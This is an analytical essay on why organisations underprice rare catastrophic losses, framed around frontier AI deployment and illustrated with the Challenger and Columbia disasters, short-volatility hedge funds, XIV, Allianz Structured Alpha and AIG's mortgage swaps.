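# Tail-risk neglect in organisations racing to deploy frontier AI

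## Why organisations underprice rare catastrophic losses

A tail risk, named for the thin far ends of a probability curve, is the chance of a very large loss that is very unlikely in any one period. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators all carry tail risks, and many researchers think that companies building frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, do too. Tail-risk neglect is acting as if such a loss were less likely or less severe than the available evidence suggests. An organisation can do this for years and look well run, because in most years it saves money on precautions and the loss does not occur.

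*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the sources of catastrophic AI risk into four groups, two of which mainly concern organisations. Competition can push companies to deploy unsafe AI systems even though this is in nobody's interest. Organisations can also have accidents, as the operators of Chernobyl and Three Mile Island did, and as NASA did with the space shuttle Challenger. No AI accident has yet reached the scale the paper considers, so a company's record gives outsiders little evidence of whether it has the danger under control or has merely been lucky.

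Some managers take a tail risk they have recognised, because the gain is theirs or because rivals would take it anyway. This knowing acceptance looks like neglect from outside, since the organisation goes ahead in both cases. The two need different remedies, because better information helps a manager who has misjudged the odds but not one who has judged them correctly and expects somebody else to bear the loss.

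An organisation may take more tail risk than it should for three obvious reasons. Its decision-makers may profit personally from the risk, like a fund manager who sells insurance against market crashes and collects a fee in every calm year. They may overlook the risk or greatly underestimate it. Or they may be under competitive pressure, because a cautious firm can lose its customers to a bolder one that takes the risk anyway.

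These explanations should leave different evidence. If pay is the cause, the people deciding understood the odds, and changing how the firm pays them should change what they do. If they did not see the risk, the private estimates they made before the disaster should be sincere but too low. If competition is the cause, managers should say that the risk is too high and ask for rules that also bind their rivals. They can ask for such rules without meaning it, so how they behave once the rules exist is stronger evidence.

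### What the firm can lose

Suppose an AI company can earn an extra $0.6bn by releasing a model early. Write p for the chance that the early release causes a disaster, L for the harm the disaster would do, and W for the most the firm can lose, which is roughly everything it owns. A bankrupt firm cannot pay more than it has, so the loss it should expect is

p × min(L, W),

where min(L, W) means the smaller of the two. Society as a whole should expect to lose p × L.

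In an illustrative case, not an estimate for any real company, a firm worth W = $100bn would gain $0.6bn from a release that has a probability p = 0.5% of causing a loss L = $500bn. The firm can lose at most $100bn, so its expected loss is $0.5bn. That is less than its gain, so it releases. Society's expected loss is $2.5bn, about four times the firm's gain. The release is worthwhile for the firm at any p below 0.6%, but for society only below 0.12%. Between those two figures, the firm expects to profit from a release that is harmful overall. Once L exceeds W, a worse disaster does not change the firm's calculation, and even a $5 trillion harm would leave its expected loss at $0.5bn. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it could cause. The part it cannot pay does not deter it.

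Everyone in this example judges the odds correctly, so the release is a case of knowing acceptance. A firm can also make the same release through neglect. Suppose the company could pay the full $500bn, but its managers believe that p is 0.1% when it is really 0.5%. They expect to lose $0.5bn, which is less than $0.6bn, so they go ahead. Full liability does not stop them, because they count the whole harm but underestimate its probability.

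The formula also applies to individual managers inside the firm. A manager can lose a job, a reputation and some unpaid bonus, which may come to a few million dollars, while the company stands to lose $100bn. So the manager may want the release even when the shareholders would not if they understood it.

Competition can weaken a firm's reason to wait. Suppose a rival is ready to release a model with the same 0.5% risk, and customers will go to whoever releases. If the firm waits, the rival takes the $0.6bn and the expected loss to society is still $2.5bn. Even managers who cared about the whole $2.5bn might conclude that waiting alone achieves nothing. This is a real argument, but it depends heavily on the assumption that a second release adds no danger. If each release carries a separate 0.5% risk, two releases carry about 1%, and by waiting, the firm halves the danger.

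A firm can't know p for a disaster that has never happened, although the argument so far assumes it can. The most readily available evidence is the firm's own clean record, which is much weaker evidence than it feels.

### How little a clean record proves

If an activity fails with probability p each time, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls below 5% when p is above about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or no complications from a new kind of operation. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out, at the usual 95% level, only death rates above about 3%.

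The shuttle had flown 24 successful missions before the Challenger disaster. For that record, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at 3/24, or 12.5%. Eypasch and colleagues state the rule only for more than 30 trials, but the exact calculation for 24 gives a similar limit of 11.7%. The flight record alone was therefore compatible with a failure rate of one in nine.

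NASA's managers estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers' estimates were roughly 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, compared the two in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report. He pointed out that, if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Establishing their figure from accident-free flights alone would take about 300,000 flights.

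The 24 successful flights should have changed anyone's estimate of the risk very little. The chance of 24 successes was 79% if the engineers were right and practically 100% if the managers were. The record therefore favoured the managers by odds of only about 1.3 to 1, while the two sides' estimates differed by a factor of a thousand.

The 12% is an upper limit, not a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such limits in later decisions to be conservative can backfire. They would rather people used everything else they know. For the shuttle, that included the range safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000.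 NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it should be.

Managers gave the lowest estimate of the failure rate for the shuttle's main engines, 1 in 100,000, but the engineers also disagreed with one another. Those at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated 1 in 10,000, while those at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300. An independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100.

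The rule of 3/n also assumes that every trial carries the same risk. If an AI company's next model is more capable than any it has released before, the company cannot use its past releases to claim even that bound on the risk. If the risk stayed at the worked example's 0.5% per release, the company would have an even chance of getting through 138 releases without a disaster.

### The O-rings and the normalisation of deviance

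Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. The O-rings, rubber rings meant to seal the joints between the segments of the booster rockets, failed to seal, and hot gas burned through.

The O-rings in the space shuttle's boosters had been giving trouble for years. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found a ring eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches, but flights continued. By March 1984 Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and had shown in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. The problem was therefore officially recorded as no constraint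 on future launches. In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far, gas got past a primary ring and heated the backup ring behind it. Thiokol concluded that this was "not desirable but is acceptable". Then a ring from an April 1985 flight was found to have lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and to have never sealed.

NASA's manager for the boosters, Lawrence Mulloy, responded with a formal launch constraint and then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. Thiokol had meanwhile tested how well the rubber rings sprang back at different temperatures. At 100°F a ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The joint was at 31°F on the morning of the accident.

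Of the 24 successful shuttle flights before Challenger, 14 returned with erosion, escaped gas or heat damage at a booster seal, according to the Rogers Commission's table. These were near misses, events that caused little harm but could have caused a catastrophe under slightly different conditions. Counting only crashes ignores near misses, which were the best evidence available. Feynman argued that if the real failure rate is not tiny, flights will show troubles and near failures well before a disaster, as these flights did.

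NASA officials found the same evidence reassuring. The erosion went only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests, so they spoke of "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode. He compared them to a bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under the load it was designed for. Such a bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

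The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for coming to treat a warning sign as acceptable because nothing bad has followed so far. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes finding this pattern in NASA's records. Each time engineers found damage, they identified it as a possible danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The flight then succeeded, and the decision became the precedent for accepting slightly more damage next time.

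Feynman compared NASA's continued shuttle launches despite O-ring erosion to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan rejects the comparison. A person playing Russian roulette knows about the bullet, so the two disagree about whether NASA knowingly accepted the risk or neglected it. Vaughan set out to write about misconduct at NASA but concluded that the Challenger accident was a mistake. The waivers that looked like broken rules followed NASA's procedures exactly. The phrase "acceptable risk" appeared in the paperwork for parts all over the shuttle. The engineers who opposed the launch the night before had prepared the earlier charts that called the erosion acceptable.

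That last fact is hard to reconcile with the view that managers gambled against their engineers' advice, and Vaughan's account of the years before 1986 seems more convincing. It does less to explain a July 1985 memo in which the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of a catastrophe. Vaughan treats "catastrophe" as a bureaucratic category, one that NASA assigned to more than 700 shuttle parts. But Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear", which is not bureaucratic language and shows that at least one person saw the danger plainly by then.

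The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that those who decided to launch were unaware of the recent history of O-ring problems and of the Thiokol engineers' continuing opposition, and that they would very probably have waited had they known. Their ignorance can be explained without anyone acting in bad faith. Vaughan describes reviews in which thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the highest. The Commission also noted with surprise that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on the eve of the launch.

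Money and schedule also mattered, but indirectly. NASA had to compete for its budget and had promised frequent flights. One booster manager told Vaughan of spending far more time on parachutes than on O-rings, because a booster that sank was expensive, whereas erosion "didn't have serious economic consequences". The small, certain cost got the attention without anyone having to decide that it mattered more than the crew's lives.

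Knowing about the problem did not prevent it from recurring. In 2003, seven years after Vaughan's book on Challenger, a piece of foam insulation struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the damage destroyed the craft on its return (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Columbia Magazine). Foam had been coming off for a long time. Vaughan recounts that a few days after the loss, the shuttle programme's manager held up a piece of foam, doubted that it could be the cause, and said "We were comfortable with it."

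### Learning the odds by experience

Psychologists can produce something similar in the laboratory, without the pressures of budgets or bosses. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two unmarked buttons, and each press drew a random outcome. They could press the buttons as often as they liked before choosing one to play for money.

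In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned about the options only by pressing buttons to sample outcomes. The median number of draws was just 15 across both buttons, and small samples tend to miss rare events. Across all the problems, 78% of the students who sampled saw the rare outcome less often than its true frequency. In the problem above, all twelve who had seen too few of the large losses took the gamble, compared with six of the other thirteen. Recent draws also predicted people's choices better than early ones, which further reduces the influence of rare events because they have usually not happened recently.

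This was one experiment with tiny stakes (32 points came to 64 cents), but the result has held up. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. On average, people chose the option that the rare event favoured 9.7 percentage points less often when they learned from experience than when they read the odds. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky, and it grew as the rare outcome got rarer. When both options were risky, it almost disappeared on one measure and shrank a good deal on another. For AI, this could mean that experience misleads managers more when they see delay as the safe option than when they think delay could ruin them too.

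Researchers disagree about how much of this is a fault in human judgement. Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that someone who has never seen the large loss may be reasoning sensibly from a bad sample. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling explains only part of the effect. Wulff and colleagues found that small samples are the largest cause, and that in about a third of trials people stopped before they had seen every possible outcome. But a gap remained even where the frequencies people saw closely matched the true ones.

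But the same research found that people who read about a rare event, with its probability stated, often give it too much weight. This is the standard result of prospect theory, the leading psychological account of choice under risk, and it helps to explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Whether people underrate a rare disaster therefore depends a great deal on how they learn about it.

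Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a parent who worries after reading that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccine. The doctor, who has vaccinated many children and probably never seen a seizure, doesn't worry. Staff who have released a series of AI models without disaster are in a position similar to the doctor's, while outsiders who have read about what such models might do are closer to the parent's. Unlike in the vaccine example, though, neither group has a true figure for the risk.

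## Funds that sold protection against market crashes

Traders in financial markets often have a figure for the risk of a rare loss, because they can look up the price of insuring against it. An investor who fears a crash buys protection from a seller, at a price that depends on how likely and how costly both think a crash would be. Sellers have still gone bust many times, often after years of excellent results. Their position, known as short volatility, earns a small regular income while markets are calm and loses heavily when they move sharply.

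### How selling protection works

The simplest protection is a put option, a contract that lets its owner sell something at a fixed price (the strike price) on a later date. A pension fund that owns shares might buy a put on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with a strike 7% below the index's current level. If the index ends above the strike, the put expires worthless and the seller keeps the premium the fund paid for it. If the index ends below the strike, the seller owes the fund the difference.

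The MIT economist Andrew Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, gives real prices for such a trade. On 20 December 1991 the S&P 500 stood at 387. A fund with $10m could have sold 2,300 put contracts with a strike of 360, expiring in March. Each contract covered 100 units of the index at $4.625 per unit, so the fund would have collected $1.06m in premiums. The index rose, and the fund would have kept all of the premiums.

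That $1.06m was the most the fund could earn. The fund would have owed $230,000 for every point the index finished below 360. If the index had finished at 312, a fall of 19%, the fund would have lost the premium and all its capital. The index had fallen by about 20% in a single day in October 1987.

A fund that sells puts can fail well before they expire. The exchange requires collateral, and more of it as the market falls. A fund that cannot find the money has to buy its puts back just when frightened investors have made them most expensive.

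Traders can make much the same bet with futures on the VIX, an index of the S&P 500's volatility over the next month, as implied by option prices. A VIX future pays out according to the level of the VIX on a set date. In calm periods these futures are usually priced above the current VIX, because people will pay extra for something that jumps in a crash. For example, if the VIX is at 13, a trader might sell a one-month future at 15. If the VIX is still at 13 when the future expires, the trader makes 2 points, or 13% of the sale price. If the VIX has jumped to 35, the trader loses 20 points, which is more than the full sale price.

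### Capital Decimation Partners

Lo simulated a hedge fund called Capital Decimation Partners that repeated the put-selling trade every month from January 1992 to December 1999, using actual market prices. Each $100 in the fund grew to $2,721, a return of about 51% a year, while $100 in the S&P 500 grew to $367. The fund lost money in 6 of the 96 months, and the index fell in 36. The fund's Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above the safe interest rate by the variability of returns, was 1.94, about twice the index's 0.98.

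Lo seems to have counted one gain of $805,000 twice in his accounts for 1992. Correcting this lowers that year's return from 46.9% to about 37% and the final sum to about $2,500. Most managers would still envy that record, but anyone who can sell options could have produced it, and Lo doubts that investors would pay hedge fund fees for the strategy if they knew what it was.

The fund's worst months were August and September 1998, after the Russian government defaulted on its debt. It lost 32% over the two months, while the index lost 14%. It then gained 27% in October and 23% in November, and finished the year up 87%. The episode was a near miss, because a fall on the scale of 1987 could have wiped the fund out, but an investor could easily have taken it as proof that the fund could survive a crisis.

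Investors who relied on standard risk measures would have seen little wrong. Many used value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio will exceed only a small share of the time, such as 5%. Lo points out that the data provide little support for such estimates. If an event has a true annual probability p of 5%, an investor would need p(1 − p)/0.01² = 475 years of records to estimate p with a standard error of one percentage point.

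Spreading money across several funds may not help either. In Lo's model, a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 1,000 hits every fund at once, and its effect on returns has ten times the variance of a fund's ordinary ups and downs. The overall correlation between two such funds is only 0.01, so they look unrelated. During the catastrophe it rises to about 0.91, so owning twenty funds would then be little safer than owning one.

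Even a full list of a fund's holdings can mislead. Lo describes a second hypothetical fund that never sells an option but buys more of a share as the price falls and sells as it rises, in proportions that reproduce the gains and losses of having sold a put. A reader of its weekly positions would probably think the manager was looking for bargains, especially if the fund traded 500 different shares this way.

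### Imitating a skilled manager

In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) concluded that it is essentially impossible for investors to design a fee that both attracts skilled managers and keeps out imitators.

Suppose a manager makes a bet every year that has a 10% chance of losing everything. If the bet is fair, its average gain is zero, so the gain g in a good year must satisfy

0.9 × (1 + g) = 1,

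which makes g 11.1%. The chance of five good years in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. More often than not, then, a manager with no skill at all can show five straight years of 11% gains.

Foster and Young illustrate this with a man named Oz, who starts a fund with $100m. Oz sells contracts that each pay $1m if some event with a 10% probability happens by the end of the year. At a fair price of $100,000 each, he can sell 111 of them and still cover every payout, because the sales bring the fund to $111m. He puts it all into government bills at 4%. Nine times out of ten the contracts expire worthless and the fund ends the year with $115.5m. Otherwise Oz pays out $111m and investors are left with $4.5m. Oz charges the usual "two and twenty", meaning 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of gains above a benchmark. Over five years he can expect to collect more than $19m in fees. If the fund crashes, he can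 open another under a different name.

The trick works for any track record. If a skilled manager would multiply investors' money by X relative to a benchmark, an imitator can arrange bets that do the same with probability 1/X and lose everything otherwise. Beating the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years gives X = 1.34, so an imitator has a 74% chance of matching it. The chance falls to 39% at 10% a year and 16% at 20%, so an imitator who aims for higher returns is much more likely to be found out. Asking for daily reports makes no difference, because the imitator can split the same total risk into many small daily risks.

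Even if investors hold back a manager's pay until the end, an imitator with no skill still gets a very good deal. Foster and Young consider a fee of 20% of the fund's excess return, paid after ten years in which the benchmark doubles. An imitator who fakes an excess return of 3% a year collects nearly 14% of the fund's original value with probability 74%, and nothing otherwise.

Investors might also require managers to put their own money in the fund, but a manager can cancel this exposure with private trades. Even without such trades, a manager loses nothing on average by holding a stake in a fair bet.

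Penalties look more promising. Suppose each manager must lock up $1m in a safe account and forfeits it if the fund crashes. A skilled manager who could have earned an extra 5% on that money gives up $50,000 by locking it up, and so wants a fee of more than $50,000. An imitator faking the same 5% succeeds with probability 1/1.05, or 95.2%, and loses the deposit the other 4.8% of the time. The expected loss is about $47,600, but the imitator also collects the fee only 95.2% of the time, and so needs a fee of more than $50,000 too. In general, with a fee F and a deposit D, the skilled manager joins if

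F > D(X − 1),

and the imitator joins if

F/X > D(1 − 1/X).

The first line is the second multiplied by X, so a deposit large enough to keep out the imitators also keeps out the skilled managers.

*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), the published version of the argument, applies it to reforms that followed the financial crisis. It concludes that postponing bonuses and clawing back pay already awarded will not stop the gaming unless investors can also see managers' positions and strategies.

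This result depends on some strong assumptions: that managers care only about their average winnings, that they can sell options at a fair price and at almost no cost, that investors see only returns, and that each manager's pay depends only on that manager's own results. The first may not hold, because a real imitator might be unwilling to risk losing a house for a fee that is slightly better than fair.

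*The Tried-Stone Scheme and a Million-Dollar Bet* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2016) drops the last assumption. In its scheme, rival managers put their deposits into a common pool, which the investor redistributes according to performance. Skilled managers can expect to win some of the weaker managers' money, which repays them for locking up their own, and the weaker managers stay away. The scheme works only if nobody can more than double the money in a single period, because one forfeited deposit cannot make up for a forgone gain of more than 100%. The paper presents the scheme as feasible but does not recommend it, since large deposits have costs of their own.

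### XIV, 5 February 2018

XIV was a note issued by the bank Credit Suisse that anyone with a brokerage account could buy like a share. Each day it was meant to move by the opposite of the percentage change in a basket of short-dated VIX futures, so if the futures fell by 2%, XIV was meant to rise by 2%. For years the stock market had been about half as turbulent as its historical average, according to BloombergQuint's *The Day The Vix Doubled*, and new products had opened volatility trading to the public. XIV nearly tripled in value in 2017.

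On 5 February 2018 the S&P 500 fell by 4%. It had fallen further in a day as recently as 2011, but the VIX rose by 20 points, its largest daily rise since the 1987 crash (BIS, *The equity market turbulence of 5 February*, 2018). Products that bet against volatility lost more than 90% of their value in one day. One of them, Credit Suisse's XIV, fell from about $108 a note to about $4, and the bank ended it later that month. *Volmageddon and the Failure of Short Volatility Products* (CFA Institute) summarises the research on why these products lost so much.

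The products' own trading made the loss worse. Suppose a product like XIV has $2bn of assets and has therefore sold $2bn of VIX futures. (If the product is a note, the issuing bank does this trading to cover its promise to the holders.) If the futures rise by 10%, the product loses $200m and has $1.8bn left, but the futures it has sold are now worth $2.2bn. It must buy $400m of futures that afternoon to reduce this to $1.8bn, matching its assets for the next day. In general, if the futures rise by a fraction x, a product that started the day with assets A must buy futures worth 2xA.

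Some other products promised investors twice the daily gain on VIX futures. If the futures rise by x in a day, a product that started with assets of A now has A(1 + 2x). It needs futures worth twice that but holds only 2A(1 + x), so it too has to buy 2xA. These products and those that had bet on calm therefore all needed to buy the same futures at about the same time, near the close of trading. Their buying raised the price, which increased the losses of the products betting on calm and the amount that both kinds of product had to buy. A product like XIV loses all its assets if the futures rise by 100% in a day.

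Expected volatility in other markets, including interest rates and currencies, moved much less that day. Maizels (2018), in *Is the tail wagging the dog*, attributes some of the rise in the VIX to this rebalancing. The BIS analysts Vladyslav Sushko and Grant Turner found that the VIX rose far more than expectations of future volatility did, and suggested that the spike was largely due to the market's internal dynamics (ETF Stream's *BIS examination presents VIX verdict*). An investor who had studied decades of VIX data could have missed this danger, because it came partly from the growth of the products.

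People could have known about the risk, though. According to CAIA, an association for investment professionals, Vineer Bhansali and Lawrence Harris had been circulating a paper since November 2017 on how short-volatility trades could feed a spiral of falling share prices and rising volatility. They feared a broader sell-off than the one in February, with other automatic strategies selling too. Credit Suisse had also disclosed the risk in XIV's prospectus, which warned buyers that the note's long-term expected value was zero. The buyers may have understood this and gambled, or looked only at the returns for 2017.

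### Allianz's Structured Alpha funds

A US subsidiary of the German insurer Allianz ran the Structured Alpha funds for pension schemes and other institutions. The managers sold options to earn income and told clients that they also bought options to protect the funds against a crash. This misled clients about the risk, because the managers bought cheaper options than they had promised, which would start to pay only after a much deeper fall in the market. When the pandemic hit markets in February and March 2020, the funds lost more than $7bn, according to US prosecutors.

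The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the managers had altered the risk reports they sent to investors. In one report, they changed the projected loss in a market crash from 42.15% to 4.15% by deleting a digit. In another case, they changed the loss shown for one day from about 18% to about 9%. The subsidiary pleaded guilty to securities fraud in May 2022, and the settlement totalled about $6bn in restitution, fines and forfeited profits. The funds' lead manager pleaded guilty to fraud in 2024.

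This is the clearest case here of people recognising a tail risk and leaving others to bear it. Someone who changes 42 to 4 has read the original figure and knows that clients would object to it. The managers may still have thought a crash very unlikely and so underestimated the risk they were hiding.

Allianz could pay $6bn, so its shareholders bore much of a loss that would otherwise have stayed with the pension schemes. A small independent fund that had done the same would have had too little money to compensate them.

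### What crash sellers earned

Two blowups say little about how the trade does on average. For that, researchers have turned to databases of hedge fund returns.

Jiang and Kelly (2012), in *Tail Risk and Hedge Fund Returns*, studied 6,252 funds between 1994 and 2009. They measured the market's tail risk each month by how extreme the worst 5% of daily returns across American shares were. They then sorted the funds by how their returns had moved with this measure over the previous two years. The fifth of funds that suffered most when tail risk rose earned 0.85% a month above the safe rate, while the fifth that suffered least earned 0.36%. The difference, nearly 6% a year, barely changed when Jiang and Kelly adjusted for other known sources of return.

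In *Tail risk in hedge funds*, Agarwal, Ruenzi and Weigert (2017) measured tail risk more directly, for funds that invest mainly in shares. They estimated how often a fund's worst months were also the stock market's worst, and multiplied this by the size of the fund's bad losses relative to the market's. Funds with the most tail risk later earned 4.68% a year more than those with the least, after a similar adjustment. The two methods are quite different, so their agreement makes it more likely that the extra return is real.

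Funds that lost more in the 1998 crisis tended to do worse in the 2007–08 crisis too. Jiang and Kelly studied 603 funds that survived 1998 and were still operating in June 2007. For each percentage point a fund had lost in late 1998, it did 0.56 points worse between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for fund size, fees and other characteristics, the figure fell to 0.37 but remained statistically significant. Returns in 1998 explained only 8.8% of the differences between funds in the later crisis, so an investor could not have used them to identify the losers reliably. The test also leaves out every fund that the 1998 crisis destroyed, including Long-Term Capital Management.

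### Fair premium or neglect

A defender of these funds could say that they are insurers. A company that insures houses against hurricanes also makes money in most years and loses a lot in a few, and nobody accuses it of neglect. Lo makes a similar point about catastrophe reinsurers, which insure other insurers. They take on tail risk fully aware of the possible losses, and they set aside capital to match.

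The return studies support this defence. Jiang and Kelly's period includes the 1998 crisis and most of the one that began in 2007, and their returns are after fees. Investors in the most exposed funds therefore came out ahead on average, even with these crises included. If the price is fair, these funds should earn some extra return, because they lose money when everyone else does and investors reasonably want to be paid for that.

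Two crises are still a small sample. Jiang and Kelly cite research by Santa-Clara and Yan, which found that investors often feared larger crashes in the S&P 500 than any that occurred in the period studied. The buyers of protection may have been too frightened, or they may have paid a fair price for insurance against a disaster that happened not to come. In the second case, the sellers' average return over those years makes the trade look better than it was.

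A fair premium also doesn't show that the people taking the risk understood it. A fund can charge a fair price and still keep too little capital to survive the loss, or fail to tell its investors that they are selling insurance. Capital Decimation Partners would have both problems even if every put it sold were fairly priced.

Some managers evidently did understand the danger. Agarwal and colleagues found that funds' actual tail risk in October 2008 was significantly lower than it would have been if the funds had kept their pre-crisis shares. Funds had sold some of the shares most sensitive to a crash, and had bought more puts before the crisis began.

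Tail risk also seems to depend on managers' financial incentives. Agarwal and colleagues found more of it where managers had stronger incentives from performance fees, and Jiang and Kelly found more where managers had none of their own money in the fund. Both findings fit the idea that managers knowingly take risks with other people's money, but neither study rules out that cautious people may simply be more willing both to invest alongside their clients and to avoid crash risk. Agarwal and colleagues also found more tail risk in funds that borrowed, whereas Jiang and Kelly found less. This disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on any single link between a fund's features and its tail risk.

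More recent evidence comes from confidential filings that large hedge funds must make to US regulators, which avoids the problem of funds choosing what to report. Andrews and Gadgil (2024), in *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting*, used filings for 2013 to 2022 to study funds below their high-water mark, the past peak that a fund must regain before its manager can earn a performance fee again. The monthly returns of funds below this mark in June varied more in the second half of the year, by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 4%. The effect is small, and variability is a poor guide to tail risk because a fund that sells crash protection can have unusually steady returns until the crash.

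The repeated losses in 1998 and 2008 are harder to interpret. Jiang and Kelly see them as a sign that exposure to crashes is part of some funds' business model. Managers who had overlooked the risk should have learned about it in 1998, so those who took it again presumably thought it worth taking. But the two crises were nine years apart, and people in the button-pressing experiments gave recent outcomes more weight than early ones, so a manager could have learned about the risk in 1998 and largely forgotten it by 2007.

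We cannot tell from returns alone what these managers believed. How they invested their own savings would be better evidence, and researchers have been able to find this out for some of the bankers who dealt in mortgage securities before 2008.

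## Banks and mortgage securities before 2008

Before 2008, banks and insurers earned small, steady fees for bearing the risk that house prices would fall across the whole United States. When prices fell, these firms lost far more than they had earned. Economists still disagree about whether the managers failed to see the danger, or understood it and gambled because their pay rewarded them for doing so. Part of the evidence comes from when bank chiefs sold their shares and what houses mortgage bankers bought for themselves.

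### How AIG insured mortgage securities

The American insurer AIG made one of the largest of these bets through its unit AIG Financial Products, which insured collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. To make a CDO, a bank pools the riskier slices of many mortgage securities and sells ranked claims on the pool. The lowest claims absorb the first losses, and the top claims lose money only after all the claims below them have been wiped out. Rating agencies gave the top claims their best grade, AAA, even though most of the pool had much lower grades.

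The rating agencies reasoned that the pooled securities were unlikely to fail together. Suppose a pool holds ten bonds, each with a 10% chance of failing, and the top claim loses money only if at least five fail. If the bonds fail independently, the chance of that is 0.16%. If they all depend on national house prices and so fail or survive together, the chance is 10%. In that case, an agency that judged each bond correctly but assumed the failures were independent would underestimate the risk to the top claim about sixtyfold.

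AIG insured these top claims by selling credit default swaps, in which the buyer pays a regular premium and the seller covers the loss if a security defaults. A swap's payoff is close to that of a put option, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which Congress set up to monitor the bailouts. Insurers must set aside reserves for the policies they sell, but that rule did not apply to swaps. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, quotes Gene Park, a managing director in the unit, who said the aim was to find deals that were "virtually riskless, and get paid a small premium".

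The unit's operating income grew from $131m in 1994 to $949m in 2006. In 2007 it lost $11.5bn, which the Congressional Oversight Panel puts at twice the unit's total net income for 1994 to 2006. The losses were caused by 125 of its roughly 44,000 contracts.

AIG had promised many of its customers collateral if the insured securities fell in price or if its own credit rating fell. It could therefore run out of cash before any CDO defaulted, much as a seller of puts can fail before they expire. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) reports that customers had demanded $23.4bn in collateral by Friday 12 September 2008. On Monday all three big rating agencies downgraded AIG, and the demands rose to $32.0bn, of which AIG had paid $19.6bn. The Federal Reserve intervened the next day.

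AIG eventually lost more than $30bn on its CDO swaps. It lost at least $21bn more through another part of the company, which lent out AIG's life insurers' bonds and invested much of the cash it received in mortgage securities. The US government committed up to $182.3bn to the rescue. It got back about $23.1bn more than it paid out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG*, but this cash figure doesn't include the full economic cost of the help.

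In August 2007 the head of the unit, Joseph Cassano, told investors that it was hard to imagine "losing $1 in any of those transactions". Cassano (2010) later testified that he meant losses from actual defaults, not accounting losses from falling prices. The two kinds of loss did differ. In late 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged to buy the insured CDOs for about 47% of their face value, but by October 2014 write-downs had reached only 12% of the original face value. Still, 12% was a substantial loss, and about a third of the principal was still outstanding. McDonald and Paulson reject the claim that the securities were sure to pay in full.

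Some of Cassano's staff had been worried for years. A consultant told Park that riskier home loans made up only a small share of the mortgages behind the CDOs, but a colleague checked and found that the share was far higher. Park called the business "horrendous", according to *The Madness*, another chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report. Park did not claim to know that a crash was coming, but said he was not "getting paid enough to stand on these tracks".

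Around the end of 2005, Park and others persuaded Cassano to stop insuring new subprime CDOs (subprime loans go to borrowers with weak credit). The unit still completed the deals in progress and hedged very little of what it had already sold. It also overlooked that the managers of some CDOs could replace old mortgages with new ones, so loans from 2006 and 2007, the worst years, ended up in pools that AIG had insured earlier.

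While one part of AIG was getting out of the housing market, its bond-lending business was buying mortgage securities faster than before. This looks more like neglect than a calculated gamble, at least at the level of the whole firm. Lewis, a senior risk manager at AIG, similarly told the commission that the company had been wrong about how bad things could get (Lewis (2010)).

### The case for pay

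The economist Raghuram Rajan warned about tail risk in 2005, at an event honouring Alan Greenspan, the retiring chairman of the Federal Reserve. Rajan argued that financial managers had reason to take risks that usually paid well but very occasionally ended in disaster. In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Rajan (2005) added that firms could make such disasters more likely by all behaving the same way. He also doubted that banks would be able to supply cash to the markets if a disaster came, and he proposed changing managers' incentives.

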